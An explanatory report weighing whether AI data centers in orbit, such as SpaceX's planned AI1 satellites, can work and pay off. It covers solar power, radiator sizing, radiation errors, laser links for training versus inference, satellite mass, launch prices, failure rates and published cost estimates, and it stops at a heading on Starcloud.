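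Musk's original sentence said only that Earth could not supply AI "without imposing hardship", and the evidence better supports that narrower claim. On 3 November 2026, American voters decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers in ten states, by a CNBC count reported by Political Wire, and sided against the data centers in nearly every one. Opponents complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution. The unpermitted turbines in Southaven are one source of such pollution. Local votes can delay a project or move it to another county, but they cannot stop construction across the country, and many places still want the investment.

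## Whether data centers can work in orbit: power, heat, radiation and links

A satellite needs no county permit or grid connection, but it must generate its own electricity, shed its own heat and keep working under constant radiation, and it can exchange data only by laser or radio. Open Magazine's *SpaceX-Nvidia Orbital AI Supercomputer* lists heat, radiation, bandwidth and repairs among the problems that could make space "a brutal place to run an AI factory". A few of these objections rest on physical limits, but most are about how much the satellite weighs.

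SpaceX's AI1 satellite is due to carry the equivalent of one full rack of Nvidia chips. *The heart of Starmind* (Wall, 2026) reports that Nvidia designed the hardware, called Kyber Galaxy, with SpaceX. It fits 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs into a third of the usual space, according to *Nvidia and SpaceX want to put 72-GPU Kyber Galaxy* (Udinmwen, 2026). AI1's peak power for computing is 150 kilowatts, but most studies use a round figure of 100.

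### Power

If solar cells turn 30 percent of the sunlight in orbit into electricity, 100 kilowatts requires a panel slightly smaller than a tennis court:

100,000 W ÷ (1,361 W/m² × 0.30) = 245 m²

This assumes constant sunlight. In most low orbits, a satellite spends up to 36 minutes of every 97-minute lap in the Earth's shadow, according to *Disaggregated LLM Inference in Space* (Troch, Sanchez-Vital and colleagues, 2026). To compute continuously, it needs batteries and extra panels to charge them, which can make up about a third of the mass of its components.

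A dawn-dusk orbit avoids most of that. The satellite passes close to both poles and follows the line between day and night, so it is almost always in sunlight. The orbit has to turn by about one degree a day to keep up as the Earth moves around the Sun. At an altitude of 650 kilometers and a tilt of 98 degrees to the equator, the pull of the Earth's equatorial bulge turns it at that rate without using fuel. *Heterogeneous Space Data Centers* (2026) notes that independent proposals have converged on this orbit.

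Real panels have to be larger than 245 square meters. In *Orbital Data Centers*, a fairly skeptical study from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, Turyshev (2026) allows 25 percent more power for pumps, radios and other equipment, and assumes that each square meter yields 300 watts instead of 408. Turyshev also allows for electrical losses, brief periods of shade and a 15 percent decline in output as the panels age. A megawatt of computing then needs 5,640 square meters, or 564 for 100 kilowatts. AI1 would need between about 370 square meters in the ideal case and 850 on Turyshev's assumptions.

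Engineers know how to build panels of that size, but their weight is a problem. The newest panels on the International Space Station produce 61.5 watts per kilogram, according to *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (Gaalema, Indyk and Staley, 2026). At that rate, 150 kilowatts of panels would weigh 2.4 tons, which is more than the about 2.1 tons that AI1's advertised 70 kilowatts per ton implies for the whole satellite.

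### Heat

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. According to a common objection, which *xAI Blasts Off* passes on from the Associated Press, a vacuum traps heat inside objects, and getting rid of it would take novel technology. A vacuum does rule out cooling by air or water flowing past. But every satellite already sheds heat by giving off infrared light, and the Stefan–Boltzmann law says how much:

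P = ε × σ × A × T⁴

P is the power radiated in watts, A the area of the surface and T its temperature in kelvins. The emissivity ε measures how well the surface radiates compared with a perfect radiator, and σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. At 300 kelvins (27°C) and an emissivity of 0.9, each square meter gives off:

0.9 × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × 300⁴ = 413 W

At room temperature, a flat radiator gives off 413 watts per square meter from each side that faces empty space. With both sides exposed, it needs about 121 square meters to shed 100 kilowatts, half the area of the solar panel that generates that power. The shaded back of the solar panel can also radiate about as much power as the front generates, which is 408 watts per square meter. In principle, then, a satellite can shed the heat from as much computing as its solar panels can power.

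The radiator also absorbs heat from the Sun, the Earth and the rest of the satellite. Turyshev puts the absorbed heat at 150 watts per square meter and assumes other parts of the satellite block some of the radiator's view of space. With the same 25 percent of extra power for other equipment, 100 kilowatts of computing would then need 250 square meters of radiating surface at 350 kelvins (77°C), nearly double the ideal figure of 131. Cooler radiators are affected more, because the heat they absorb cancels a larger share of the heat they emit. On the same assumptions, a radiator at 300 kelvins would need about 620 square meters.

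A hotter radiator can be much smaller, because the power it emits rises with the fourth power of temperature. At 370 kelvins (97°C), the ideal two-sided panel shrinks from 121 to 52 square meters. Musk wrote in January 2026 that GPUs can run at 370 kelvins, according to *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (van Berkel, 2026), a study from Eindhoven University of Technology. Using that temperature, van Berkel calculates that a Starlink satellite producing 40 kilowatts needs 19 square meters of two-sided radiator, and finds it plausible that a 100-kilowatt satellite could also work without pumps.

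But 370 kelvins is a temperature for the chip, and the radiator has to be cooler because heat flows only from hotter things to cooler ones. The temperature drops across each layer between them. On the ground, Nvidia cools its Rubin GPU, the type planned for AI1, with liquid at 45°C, and Gaalema and colleagues estimate that the chip then reaches 85 to 90°C. The table combines their estimates for different coolant temperatures with the size of an ideal radiator at each temperature. A token is a word or part of a word that the model produces.

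| Coolant | Chip | Clock speed | Energy per token | Radiator for 100 kW | Radiator for the same number of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35°C | 40–42°C | 2.60 GHz | 0.204 J | 109 m² | 104 m² |
| 45°C | 85–90°C | 2.38 GHz | 0.213 J | 96 m² | 96 m² |
| 60°C | 103–105°C | 2.05 GHz | 0.274 J | 80 m² | 102 m² |
| 85°C | 105°C, slowed to avoid overheating | 1.35 GHz | 0.322 J | 60 m² | 90 m² |

Hot chips leak current and need a higher voltage, so they use more energy for the same work. Going from 45°C to 60°C makes the radiator 17 percent smaller per kilowatt, but each token takes 29 percent more energy, so for the same output the satellite needs a slightly larger radiator and 29 percent more solar panel area. At 85°C it would also need about three-quarters more chips, because each one runs so slowly. Gaalema and colleagues extrapolated every row except the one for 45°C, and the first row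 assumes a different cooling method, so the exact trade-off is uncertain. Still, running hot probably saves much less than Musk's remark implies.

Gaalema and colleagues at the University of Austin would instead keep the chips cool. They propose panels 1.7 meters square, each with solar cells on the front, a radiator on the back and one kilowatt of chips in between. The heat travels less than a meter, inside a flat sealed chamber where water evaporates at the chip and condenses elsewhere, so the panels need no pumps. A satellite with 16,000 of these panels would be 20 meters wide and 2.2 kilometers long, supply 16 megawatts and weigh 150 tons, within a single Starship's planned capacity. This is the best answer to the heat objection, at least in theory, but it requires custom versions of nearly every part, including a thin type of solar cell still under development.

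Small particles of debris and rock will eventually puncture some radiators. A radiator's chance of avoiding a hit falls exponentially with its area. If a radiator of 100 square meters had a 90 percent chance of lasting five years intact, one of 1,000 square meters would have a 35 percent chance. Turyshev expects designers to divide large radiators into sections that can be shut off separately, which adds valves, sensors and weight.

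Google, which is studying satellites to carry its own AI chips, doesn't regard cooling as solved either. In *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025) leave cooling, repairs and fast connections with the ground for later experiments in space.

### Radiation

Fast protons and cosmic rays in low orbit can harm a satellite's chips in two ways. Electric charge from passing particles can build up in a chip's insulating layers over the years until the chip malfunctions. Engineers measure the cumulative radiation dose in rads. A single particle can also flip a stored bit or spoil a calculation immediately, usually without lasting damage.

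Spacecraft computers often use chips hardened against radiation, but these are expensive and several generations behind, so van Berkel rules them out for AI. The plan therefore depends on ordinary chips surviving. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tested this at a cyclotron at the University of California, Davis. They put a Trillium, one of Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), and its server in a 67-megaelectronvolt proton beam while the chip ran memory tests, calculations and a working AI model. The beam was 8 centimeters wide, enough to cover both the processor and its memory. It delivered between about 2 and 1,000 rads a minute. One minute at the highest rate exceeds the dose the team expects a chip to receive in five years in orbit.

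The team estimated a dose in orbit of 150 rads a year behind shielding equivalent to 10 millimeters of aluminum, or 750 rads over a five-year life. Memory tests began to show irregularities at 2,000 rads, almost three times the five-year dose. Everything else still worked on a chip that received 15,000 rads, and the team saw no permanent failures due to the dose. *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (2025) cites NASA studies in which ordinary GPUs survived up to 6,000 rads.

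The margin depends on the shielding. Turyshev gives a five-year dose of about 5,000 rads in a similar orbit behind a few millimeters of aluminum. That is almost seven times Google's estimate and above the level at which the memory became unreliable. Ten millimeters of aluminum weighs 27 kilograms per square meter, so shielding a box one meter on each side would take about 160 kilograms, or 8 percent of AI1's weight. The tether proposal saves some of this weight by using the cooling water and its metal housing as the shield. The main drawback of protecting against cumulative damage is therefore the added weight, at least for a satellite that only has to last five years.

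Errors from single particles are harder to dismiss. The TPU silently produced a wrong result about once every 17 rads, or about nine times a year for each chip at 150 rads a year. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues calculate that a model used once per second would have one error in about 3 million uses. About once every 44 rads, the memory also had an error that its built-in correction could not repair. *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals* (2026) argues that a particle crossing stacked memory can flip a cluster of neighboring bits. This may be the reason, because common correction codes are better at repairing isolated flips.

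If Nvidia's chips behaved the same way, a satellite with 72 of them would have almost two silent errors a day and an uncorrectable memory error about every day and a half. That rate seems acceptable for a chatbot, which sometimes gives wrong answers anyway and can repeat a failed request, but one particle can spoil more than one answer. *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator* (2026) reports that a much smaller AI chip, while running at normal speed, gave 39 images in a row a label that fitted none of the test images. Google's run of a working model stopped at the first serious error, so it could not show how long such a fault would last. Operators would need to check answers regularly and reload the model when something looks wrong.

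Training is more vulnerable to radiation errors because thousands of chips work on a single calculation for months. With 8,000 satellites of 72 chips each, Google's error rate implies an uncorrectable memory error somewhere in the system every 16 seconds. Engineers usually restart from the last saved copy of the model, but that would be useless with errors this frequent. They would have to isolate each fault without stopping the other chips. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues say that the effect of radiation on training needs further study.

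### Why training needs fast links

Van Berkel makes the strongest argument against training large models in orbit, and it concerns the links between satellites. The example is a model with a trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), trained using a gigawatt of computing spread over 8,000 racks on the ground or 8,000 satellites. Each rack holds a copy of the model, processes a different batch of text and works out how its copy should change. All the racks then have to average their changes before the next step can begin.

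In van Berkel's model, one step takes 6 × 10¹⁸ calculations, which the racks on the ground finish in about 3 milliseconds. The step also involves sending about 12 terabytes from one half of the system to the other, and how long this takes depends on the network.

| Network | Capacity between the two halves, terabytes a second | Time to send 12 terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| Data center on the ground | 28,800 | 0.4 milliseconds |
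| Satellites in a cube, 100-gigabit links | 10 | 1.2 seconds |
| Satellites in a flat grid, 100-gigabit links | 2.25 | 5.3 seconds |
| Satellites in a cube, 10-terabit links | 1,000 | 12 milliseconds |
| Satellites in a flat grid, 10-terabit links | 225 | 53 milliseconds |

With links like Starlink's current lasers, which carry up to 100 gigabits a second, satellites arranged in a cube would spend 1.2 seconds exchanging data for every 3 milliseconds of calculation, making training about 400 times slower. Van Berkel concludes more cautiously that training in orbit would cost at least 100 times as much as on the ground, and calls this a rough indication.

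The result depends heavily on link speed. With links 100 times faster, as Google proposes, the same cube would be only about four times slower by this measure. Van Berkel also assumes that each step covers a million tokens. Larger batches would allow more calculation per exchange, and with batches ten times as large and Google's links, the calculation would take longer than the exchange. However, common averaging methods send the data across the network more than once, and each message has to pass through many satellites. Van Berkel accepts that faster lasers could change the result but still considers even ten years optimistic for competitive training in orbit.

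### Faster lasers and closer satellites

Google plans to connect satellites with the optical equipment that ordinary data centers use. That equipment needs a few hundred microwatts of light. A 5-watt laser shining through a 10-centimeter telescope at a satellite 5,000 kilometers away would deliver at most 1.6 microwatts, because the beam would spread into a spot at least 95 meters in radius. At long range, the light received rises fourfold each time the distance halves. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues calculate that within about 300 kilometers, one beam could carry 24 channels of 400 gigabits a second each, or almost 10 terabits a second in total. At around a kilometer, two satellites could use several beams side by side. In a laboratory bench test, the team sent 800 gigabits a second in each direction.

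The satellites would therefore fly close together. Google's example has 81 of them within a kilometer of a central satellite, with neighbors 100 to 200 meters apart. Each follows its own orbit around the Earth, and the group changes shape twice per orbit without using fuel. Correcting for the Earth's bulge takes a modest speed change of less than 3 meters per second a year for each kilometer from the center. But nobody has flown a formation this large and tight, and a collision could cause others.

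Pénot and Balakrishnan (2026), in *Designing Dense Satellite Clusters for Distributed Space-based Datacenters*, found that 367 satellites could fit in the same space. The two MIT researchers tilt the formation so that it turns like a wheel, which keeps every satellite the same distance from its neighbors. They also show that lasers could reproduce a ground-based data center's switching network if some satellites acted as switches. They estimate from a scaling formula that a three-dimensional cluster of 8,000 satellites would fit within a radius of about 3 kilometers.

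This answers part of van Berkel's objection, because the slow grids in the table are not the only possible layout. But Pénot and Balakrishnan assume that the satellites are small compared with the 100 meters between them. A square solar panel of 850 square meters, the upper estimate for AI1, would be 29 meters on a side, and a long, narrow one would extend much farther.

The speed of light limits how far apart satellites can be when they train a model together, but the delay across a few kilometers is only about 10 microseconds. The remaining obstacles are engineering problems: aiming tens of thousands of lasers, holding the formation and working around failed satellites. These may still confine training to the ground for many years.

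### Running finished models

Running a trained model, called inference, is much easier in orbit than training one. Users' requests are independent, so separate satellites can handle them without exchanging data. Van Berkel estimates that a trillion-parameter model serving many users needs only a handful of racks today, and that more efficient chips could soon fit the work into one satellite. The fast connections would then be wires inside the satellite, as in a rack on the ground, and van Berkel calls the prospects for this "promising". *Heterogeneous Space Data Centers* reaches the same view, but it relies on an earlier analysis and so adds little independent support.

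A model that needs several satellites can still run if engineers divide the work sensibly. Troch and colleagues, at the University of Antwerp and the research institute imec, compared two methods. In one, a satellite processes the user's prompt and sends the intermediate results to another satellite, which generates the answer. These results run to several gigabytes but are sent only once per request. With links of 800 gigabits a second, the transfer accounts for about 4 to 6 percent of the wait for the first word, and the satellites can be 1,000 kilometers apart.

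The second method splits each layer of the model between satellites, so data has to go back and forth at every layer for every token. For a model with 94 layers and satellites 100 kilometers apart, the travel time alone is:

94 × 2 × 0.33 milliseconds = 63 milliseconds per token

Each user would get at most 16 tokens a second, however fast the laser links were. The satellites would have to stay within about a kilometer of each other to avoid this limit. Troch and colleagues studied only communication and assumed the power, cooling and radiation problems had been solved.

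Users on the ground would notice little delay. The same team estimates that a signal takes about 5 milliseconds to reach the satellites and return if the user is directly beneath their orbit, and about 80 if the user is 10,000 kilometers to the side. That is fine for a conversation but could be a problem for a robot, or for an AI agent that has to query a computer on the ground hundreds of times in a row. *Space AI Infrastructure* (2026) proposes dividing the work, with satellites near the users handling some requests and close formations of satellites in dawn-dusk orbit acting as the main data centers.

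Turyshev reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from van Berkel, favoring long calculations, such as training runs, with data sent up in advance over interactive services. The disagreement is partly about which link matters. Turyshev looks at the link to the ground, where clouds and the satellite's movement reduce a laser's peak of 200 gigabits a second to an average of about 26. For a satellite with 100 kilowatts of computing, this allows up to 148 gigabytes of traffic per kilowatt-hour.

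Text needs far less than that. At 0.213 joules per token, a kilowatt-hour produces about 17 million tokens, or roughly 70 megabytes at 4 bytes each. Even if prompts were 100 times as long as the answers, the total would be about 7 gigabytes. Video and large files could reach Turyshev's limit, but chatbots would not, so Van Berkel seems right that orbit suits running language models much better than training them. Musk did not distinguish between running and training in his memo.

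### What the satellite weighs

Computing in orbit needs solar panels, radiators, shielding and a spacecraft to carry them. Estimates of the total weight per kilowatt of computing differ by a factor of about six.

| Design | Kilowatts per ton | Kilograms per kilowatt |
|---|---|---|
| Gaalema and colleagues' integrated panels | 107 | 9 |
| Musk's memo | 100 | 10 |
| SpaceX's AI1 | 70 | 14 |
| Starlink V2 Mini, using Google's estimate of its panels' output | 49 | 21 |
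| Turyshev's estimate | 17–29 | 34–59 |

Turyshev's panels and radiators alone weigh 29 kilograms per kilowatt, twice as much as the whole of AI1. The best solar panels in the spacecraft survey Turyshev uses produce 165 watts per kilogram, and the lightest radiators in the study weigh 2 kilograms per square meter. Using both would cut the total to about 15 kilograms per kilowatt, which is still more than AI1's, before adding any chips, structure, lasers or shielding. Panels that produce the 500 watts per kilogram Gaalema and colleagues hope for would cut it to about 8, leaving 6 for everything else within AI1's weight per kilowatt.

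Starlink is evidence that Turyshev's figures may be too pessimistic for SpaceX. If Google's estimate is right, Starlink satellites already carry 49 kilowatts of solar panels per ton of spacecraft. However, these satellites carry no GPU racks, and the figure is the panels' output in full sunlight, not the power left for computing. AI1's 150 kilowatts is also a peak, so its continuous power per ton may be lower than advertised. SpaceX has to increase power per ton by more than 40 percent over its own satellites while adding chips and cooling equipment, which is demanding for a first model but doesn't violate any physical law.

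## Whether orbital computing can pay: launch, hardware and lifetime costs

The operator of an orbital data center has to pay to build and launch every kilogram of its satellites. Sunlight is free, but the operator pays for years of electricity up front by buying solar panels and rocket flights. To come out ahead, it has to spend less on these than a competitor on the ground spends on power and buildings, and the satellites have to work long enough to recover the upfront cost.

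### The two sides of the comparison

A kilowatt-year is one kilowatt of AI chips running for a year. In orbit it costs:

(launch price per kg × kg per kW + satellite + chips) ÷ (years of service × share of full output)

On the ground it costs:

(chips + share of the building) ÷ (years of service × share of full output) + one year's electricity

Satellite, chips and building are all prices per kilowatt. The building includes cooling equipment.

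*Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), a study by the research organization Forethought, puts the current launch price at roughly $1,500 a kilogram. At the memo's 10 kilograms per kilowatt, that is $15,000 per kilowatt. At $200 a kilogram, launch would cost $2,000 per kilowatt. A kilowatt running for five years uses 43,800 kilowatt-hours, which cost about $2,600 at 6 cents each. Launch at the current price therefore costs almost six times as much as the electricity it replaces, while launch at $200 a kilogram would cost somewhat less.

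The chips cost far more than either the electricity or the cheaper launch. Forethought puts computing hardware at $25.6 billion per gigawatt, or $25,600 per kilowatt. Separate figures for Nvidia's older H100 chip give a roughly similar cost. Space Insider's *Orbital AI Infrastructure* prices each chip at $30,000 to $40,000, and Varma's *Musk’s Space Data Centers Are a Bet That Moore’s Law Stays Slow* gives 10.2 kilowatts for an eight-chip server, so the chips cost between $23,500 and $31,400 per kilowatt.

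Varma also estimates that a data center costs about $11 million per megawatt to build. If the building lasts 20 years, five years' use of it costs $2,750 per kilowatt. Adding 20 percent for cooling brings the five-year electricity cost to $3,150 per kilowatt. The total on the ground is $31,500 per kilowatt over five years, or $6,300 a year, before staff, taxes and interest. Chips make up 81 percent of that and electricity 10 percent.

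SpaceX's amended prospectus, the *S-1/A*, states that energy for its AI satellites will cost almost nothing at the margin. That may be right, but energy is only a tenth of the total cost. Even if satellites and launches were free, moving to orbit could save at most 19 percent, because the chips cost the same in both places. SpaceX also plans to make its own chips. Cheaper chips would make location matter more, but they would also reduce the cost of computing on the ground.

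### Varying the weight, the satellite and the lifetime

The price of the satellite is the least certain input. A commenter on a forum version of Forethought's study, *Will we really put data centers in space*, understands it to assume $4 per watt for the frame, other subsystems and assembly, excluding solar panels, radiators and chips, and thinks other manufacturers charge about a hundred times as much. The table uses $4,000 per kilowatt for the whole satellite apart from the chips, which favors orbital computing. Except where a row is marked otherwise, it also assumes launch at $200 a kilogram, the weight given in the memo, five years of service and no failures.

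| Case | Orbit, $ per kilowatt-year | Ground, $ per kilowatt-year | Orbit compared with ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch at $1,500 a kilogram | 8,920 | 6,300 | 42% more |
| Launch at $200 a kilogram | 6,320 | 6,300 | About equal |
| Free launch | 5,920 | 6,300 | 6% less |
| Satellite weighs 40 kg per kilowatt | 7,520 | 6,300 | 19% more |
| Satellite costs $8,000 per kilowatt | 7,120 | 6,300 | 13% more |
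| 10% of satellites fail each year | 8,030 | 6,300 | 27% more |
| Chips last three years in both places | 10,530 | 9,710 | 8% more |
| Chips last eight years in both places | 3,950 | 4,380 | 10% less |

Launch cost is weight times the price per kilogram, so extra weight adds more to the cost when launch is expensive. The extra weight of SpaceX's AI1 satellite, at about 14 kilograms per kilowatt instead of 10, would add about $1,290 per kilowatt-year at a launch price of $1,500 a kilogram, but only about $170 at $200. Once launch is cheap, the satellite's price and reliability matter more than further cuts in the launch price.

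A longer working life benefits orbital data centers more than those on the ground, because a satellite's operator has already paid for its power. But chips that still work after eight years may no longer be worth running.

### How cheap launch could become

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues at Google set the best-known threshold for launch prices, $200 a kilogram by about 2035. They found that SpaceX's price per kilogram had fallen by about 20 percent each time the total mass the company had launched doubled. They start from the debut of Falcon Heavy, SpaceX's largest operational rocket, when the price was about $1,800 and the total was about 400 tons. Reaching $200 at that rate would take another 370,000 tons, or about 180 Starship flights a year for ten years, each carrying 200 tons. The current version of Starship carries 100 tons, so it would need twice as many flights.

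Prices have not followed this curve since. According to SpaceX, its Falcon rockets had launched about 7,400 tons in total by March 2026. If prices had followed the curve, they would have fallen to about $700 by then. Forethought's current figure is more than twice that, and Varma's figure for Falcon 9 is $2,700. SpaceX had little competition, so its costs may have fallen while its prices did not. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues cite estimates that its profit margin is as high as 75 percent.

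They also estimated Starship's costs directly, from the planned design of a later version. Launch would cost SpaceX about $460 a kilogram if it used each rocket once, at most $60 if it used each part ten times, and about $15 with a hundred uses. Forethought is less optimistic. It estimates $93 a kilogram with ten flights per vehicle and $51 with 25, assuming that a Starship costs $90 million to build and $5 million per flight to operate. Those figures are for 150 tons per flight, and they rise to $140 and $76 at 100 tons.

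SpaceX aims to cut the cost of reaching orbit by at least 99 percent from a historical average of $18,500 a kilogram, to $185 or less. It launches its own satellites at cost rather than at the price it charges customers, but this is an advantage over rivals only if it has flights to spare. While Starship flights are scarce, every one that carries AI satellites displaces Starlink satellites or a paying customer.

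### Failures, aging chips and the cost of money

On the ground, technicians replace broken chips. Forethought reports that Meta had 419 hardware failures in 54 days in a cluster of 16,384 GPUs, about one every three hours. Forethought derives an annual failure rate of 9 percent from Meta's experience. Counting all 419 failures would give 17 percent, so the 9 percent figure probably covers only the GPUs.

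A satellite that loses 9 percent of its computing capacity each year, and that nobody can repair, will have lost 38 percent after five years. Forethought therefore adds 38 percent to the cost of launch and all hardware except chips. That is probably too much, because the chips fail gradually. The satellite would average about 80 percent of its original capacity over the five years, so 25 percent more hardware would make up the difference.

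Turyshev gets a similar 27 percent, but from losing 10 percent of whole satellites each year. Losing a whole satellite is much more expensive because its working chips are lost too. Losing 4 percent of satellites a year would cost about as much as a ground operator spends on electricity.

SpaceX plans to test chips thoroughly before launch so that those likely to fail early fail on the ground. It also plans to shift work away from satellites that break down. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues suggest launching spare chips. Starlink's record on debris is encouraging, as Forethought counts no confirmed failures from it in about 27,000 satellite-years.

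Lower output has the same effect as failures. SpaceX says AI1's computing power averages 120 kilowatts and peaks at 150. If AI1 carries enough chips for the peak but can power only four-fifths of them continuously, it needs 25 percent more chips for the same work. Ground data centers also have idle chips, so only the difference counts. But if chips in orbit produced 9 percent less than the same chips on the ground, that would cancel the saving on electricity.

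Chips also lose value as better ones appear. In Turyshev's illustration, a decline of 20 percent a year raises the penalty from 27 percent to 93 percent. Most of that increase would also occur on the ground, where chips age just as fast. On the same assumption, a ground operator with no failures would have a penalty of 58 percent. Orbit can add a delay, however. If a chip takes six months longer to enter service in a satellite than in a building, it loses almost 10 percent of its value in that time. The owner of a satellite also has to replace the panels and radiators along with the chips, while a ground operator can install new chips in the old building.

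Financing makes the comparison harder for orbit. A company on the ground pays for electricity as it uses it, but nearly all the cost of a satellite comes before it earns anything. Turyshev uses the standard formula for the yearly payment on a loan:

yearly payment = amount borrowed × r(1 + r)ⁿ ÷ ((1 + r)ⁿ − 1)

Here r is the interest rate and n the number of years. Repaying a five-year loan of $31,600 per kilowatt costs $7,910 a year at 8 percent and $8,550 at 11 percent. If lenders charged three percentage points more because the technology was unproven, that would add $640 a year, slightly more than the cost of the electricity. SpaceX can borrow cheaply against its other businesses, so the higher rate is a bigger obstacle for startups.

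Insurance at 2 percent of the value each year would add about the same cost again. A company with thousands of satellites might forgo insurance and absorb the losses, which are already counted in the failure rate.

### Published estimates

Google's $200 threshold is based only on comparing launch costs with the cost of power on the ground. At that price, launching a satellite like Starlink's V2 Mini would cost $810 a year for each kilowatt of solar power over five years, compared with $570 to $3,000 a year for a kilowatt of power in an American data center. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues say that this is not a full economic analysis. It leaves out the chips, the buildings and the cost of making the satellites. If the satellites cost $4,000 per kilowatt to make, they would add another $800 a year for each kilowatt. Google Research's *Exploring a space-based, scalable AI infrastructure system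 design*, a summary for general readers, makes a broader comparison, between the cost of "launching and operating" the data center and energy costs on the ground.

Forethought's study is the most complete published comparison. It gives the cost of a gigawatt of computing over five years, including $25.6 billion for chips in every case.

| Scenario | Cost over five years, $ billions |
|---|---|
| Ground, connected to the grid | 37.6 |
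| Ground, own solar power with gas backup | 36.8 |
| Ground, own power with full battery storage | 42.5 |
| Orbit, launch at $250 a kilogram | 48.2 |
| Orbit, launch at $100 a kilogram | 35.0 |
| Orbit, launch at $50 a kilogram and much lighter servers | 30.3 |

Forethought estimates that orbit becomes competitive at a launch price of around $100 a kilogram. This is lower than the $200 threshold partly because its satellites are heavier. In its slower forecast, 1,095 Starship flights carry 4 gigawatts of capacity, or about 41 kilograms per kilowatt if each flight carries 150 tons. In its best case for orbit, computing there costs 18 percent less than the cheapest option on the ground. Forethought expects orbital data centers to be insignificant before 2030 but thinks they could account for much of new data center construction during the 2030s. Bain & Company also expects growth to begin in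 the early 2030s.

Turyshev's result looks worse for orbit. At 40 kilograms per kilowatt, building and launching the satellite can cost no more than $250 to $1,000 per kilogram in total if it is to match the $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt spent on power equipment and buildings on the ground. At AI1's advertised weight, the limit is $700 to $2,800 per kilogram. The comparison favors the ground by leaving out the cost of electricity, but it also favors orbit by not adjusting for lifespan, since a satellite lasts about five years and a building may last 20.

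SpaceX's own data centers on the ground may be the hardest competition for orbital computing. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing* reports that an earlier draft of the prospectus put the cost of the first two Colossus II clusters at $2.7 million per megawatt, about a quarter of the industry benchmark. That figure must exclude the chips. With buildings that cheap, computing on the ground would cost about $5,890 per kilowatt-year, slightly less than the earlier table's figure for orbital computing with free launch. The gap could close if electricity from xAI's gas turbines costs well over 6 cents a kilowatt-hour.

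Other estimates are harder to compare because they cover different things:

- Varma puts the satellite at 30 to 41 tons per megawatt. At Falcon 9's price, launching the lighter version costs $80 million, seven times as much as building a megawatt on the ground.
- Futurum's *Terrestrial Data Centers Are Getting Expensive Enough to Make Space Cheap* gives $75 a watt in orbit and $17 on the ground, before chips. It points out that next-generation Nvidia systems may cost $100 a watt. But the satellite's operator has to buy those systems too, so higher chip prices shrink the gap only as a percentage, and it remains $58 a watt.
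- Space Insider calculates that launching 1,000 GPUs at $100 a kilogram would cost $1,600 each. That implies 16 kilograms per GPU, about the weight of the server alone by Varma's figures, with nothing left for solar panels or radiators.
- The startup Starcloud is aiming for about 5 cents a kilowatt-hour with its next satellite, according to The Next Web. Over five years that is $2,190 per kilowatt. At the memo's weight, it leaves $219 a kilogram for building and launching everything except the chips. Forethought found Starcloud's published costs too optimistic.
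- Amanda Peterson Corio, Google's head of data center energy, said in November 2026 that data centers in space could cost up to 100 times as much as on Earth, according to TechRadar's *Just a moonshot?*. That is hard to believe of the total including chips. It is closer to what Google's own paper implies for power alone, if the satellites are as heavy for their power as those of the internet provider OneWeb and fly at current prices.

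Morningstar's *Why We Think the SpaceX IPO Is Overvalued* estimates the probabilities of three scenarios for orbital data centers rather than their costs. It gives a 7 percent chance to a "moonshot" in which SpaceX reuses Starship routinely and orbital data centers undercut those on the ground, eventually supplying a fifth of the AI computing capacity Morningstar forecasts for 2040 outside Russia and China. In a middle scenario, with a 50 percent chance, they supply about 4 percent, mostly for work that can tolerate delays. In the third, with a 43 percent chance, they offer no advantage and SpaceX abandons them around 2028.

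Morningstar puts the chance that orbital computing works at all at 57 percent, not 7 percent. It is also unclear how much of the doubt behind the 7 percent figure concerns Starship. Morningstar describes the figure as the combined probability of reusable rockets and successful data centers, but its forecasts for the rocket business assume 340 Starship flights a year by 2035 in all three scenarios. The moonshot's size is also questionable, because 59,000 satellites of 100 kilowatts each would supply 5.9 gigawatts, about half of the 11.6 gigawatts Morningstar gives.

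### Is speed worth more than a lower price?

Orbital computing could be faster to deploy than data centers on the ground, even if it costs more. Forethought reports waits of up to five years for a grid connection in many parts of the United States, and at least $98 billion of projects that local opposition had blocked or delayed by mid-2025. A satellite operator deals mainly with two federal agencies and can keep launching once it has their approval.

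The potential gain from an additional year of operation is large compared with the electricity bill. Morningstar's moonshot scenario assumes revenue of $225 billion a year from 11.6 gigawatts, or about $19,400 per kilowatt. Subtracting $6,300 for costs leaves $13,100, which equals the extra five-year cost per kilowatt of using orbit at the current launch price and the weight given in the memo. On these figures, one additional year of operation would cover the entire extra cost. But computing may not stay that profitable, especially if companies manage to build as much of it as they plan.

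SpaceX also has a strategic reason to accept losses at first. Forethought thinks competitors are three to five years behind Starship, which could give SpaceX time to secure customers and orbits before anyone else can launch as cheaply.

Satellites may not be faster to deploy than ground data centers at first, though. SpaceX plans to begin making them in large numbers in late 2027 at the earliest. Under the site approvals in force when Forethought wrote in May 2026, Starship could fly at most 145 times a year, enough to launch about half a gigawatt of computing at the satellite weights Forethought assumed. Forethought also found that permits and grid delays were not yet a firm limit on building data centers on the ground, because companies can generate their own power. xAI did this for Colossus II, whose first cluster came online in 91 days. Speed is therefore a better reason to build in orbit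 for a company that can't get power on the ground than for SpaceX, at least until xAI runs short of sites or turbines.

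## Other companies' and China's orbital computing projects

Other companies were pursuing orbital computing before SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026. The startup Starcloud put a data center chip in orbit in November 2025, and Google outlined its own plan for AI satellites the same month, The Jerusalem Post reported.

Like Musk, Starcloud and Google want satellites to do AI work that now runs on the ground. Several other companies process pictures and sensor readings aboard satellites so they can send down a short answer instead of the raw data. This needs only small computers and can be worthwhile at today's launch prices, so its success would be little evidence that a chatbot can run more cheaply in space than on the ground.

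### Starcloud

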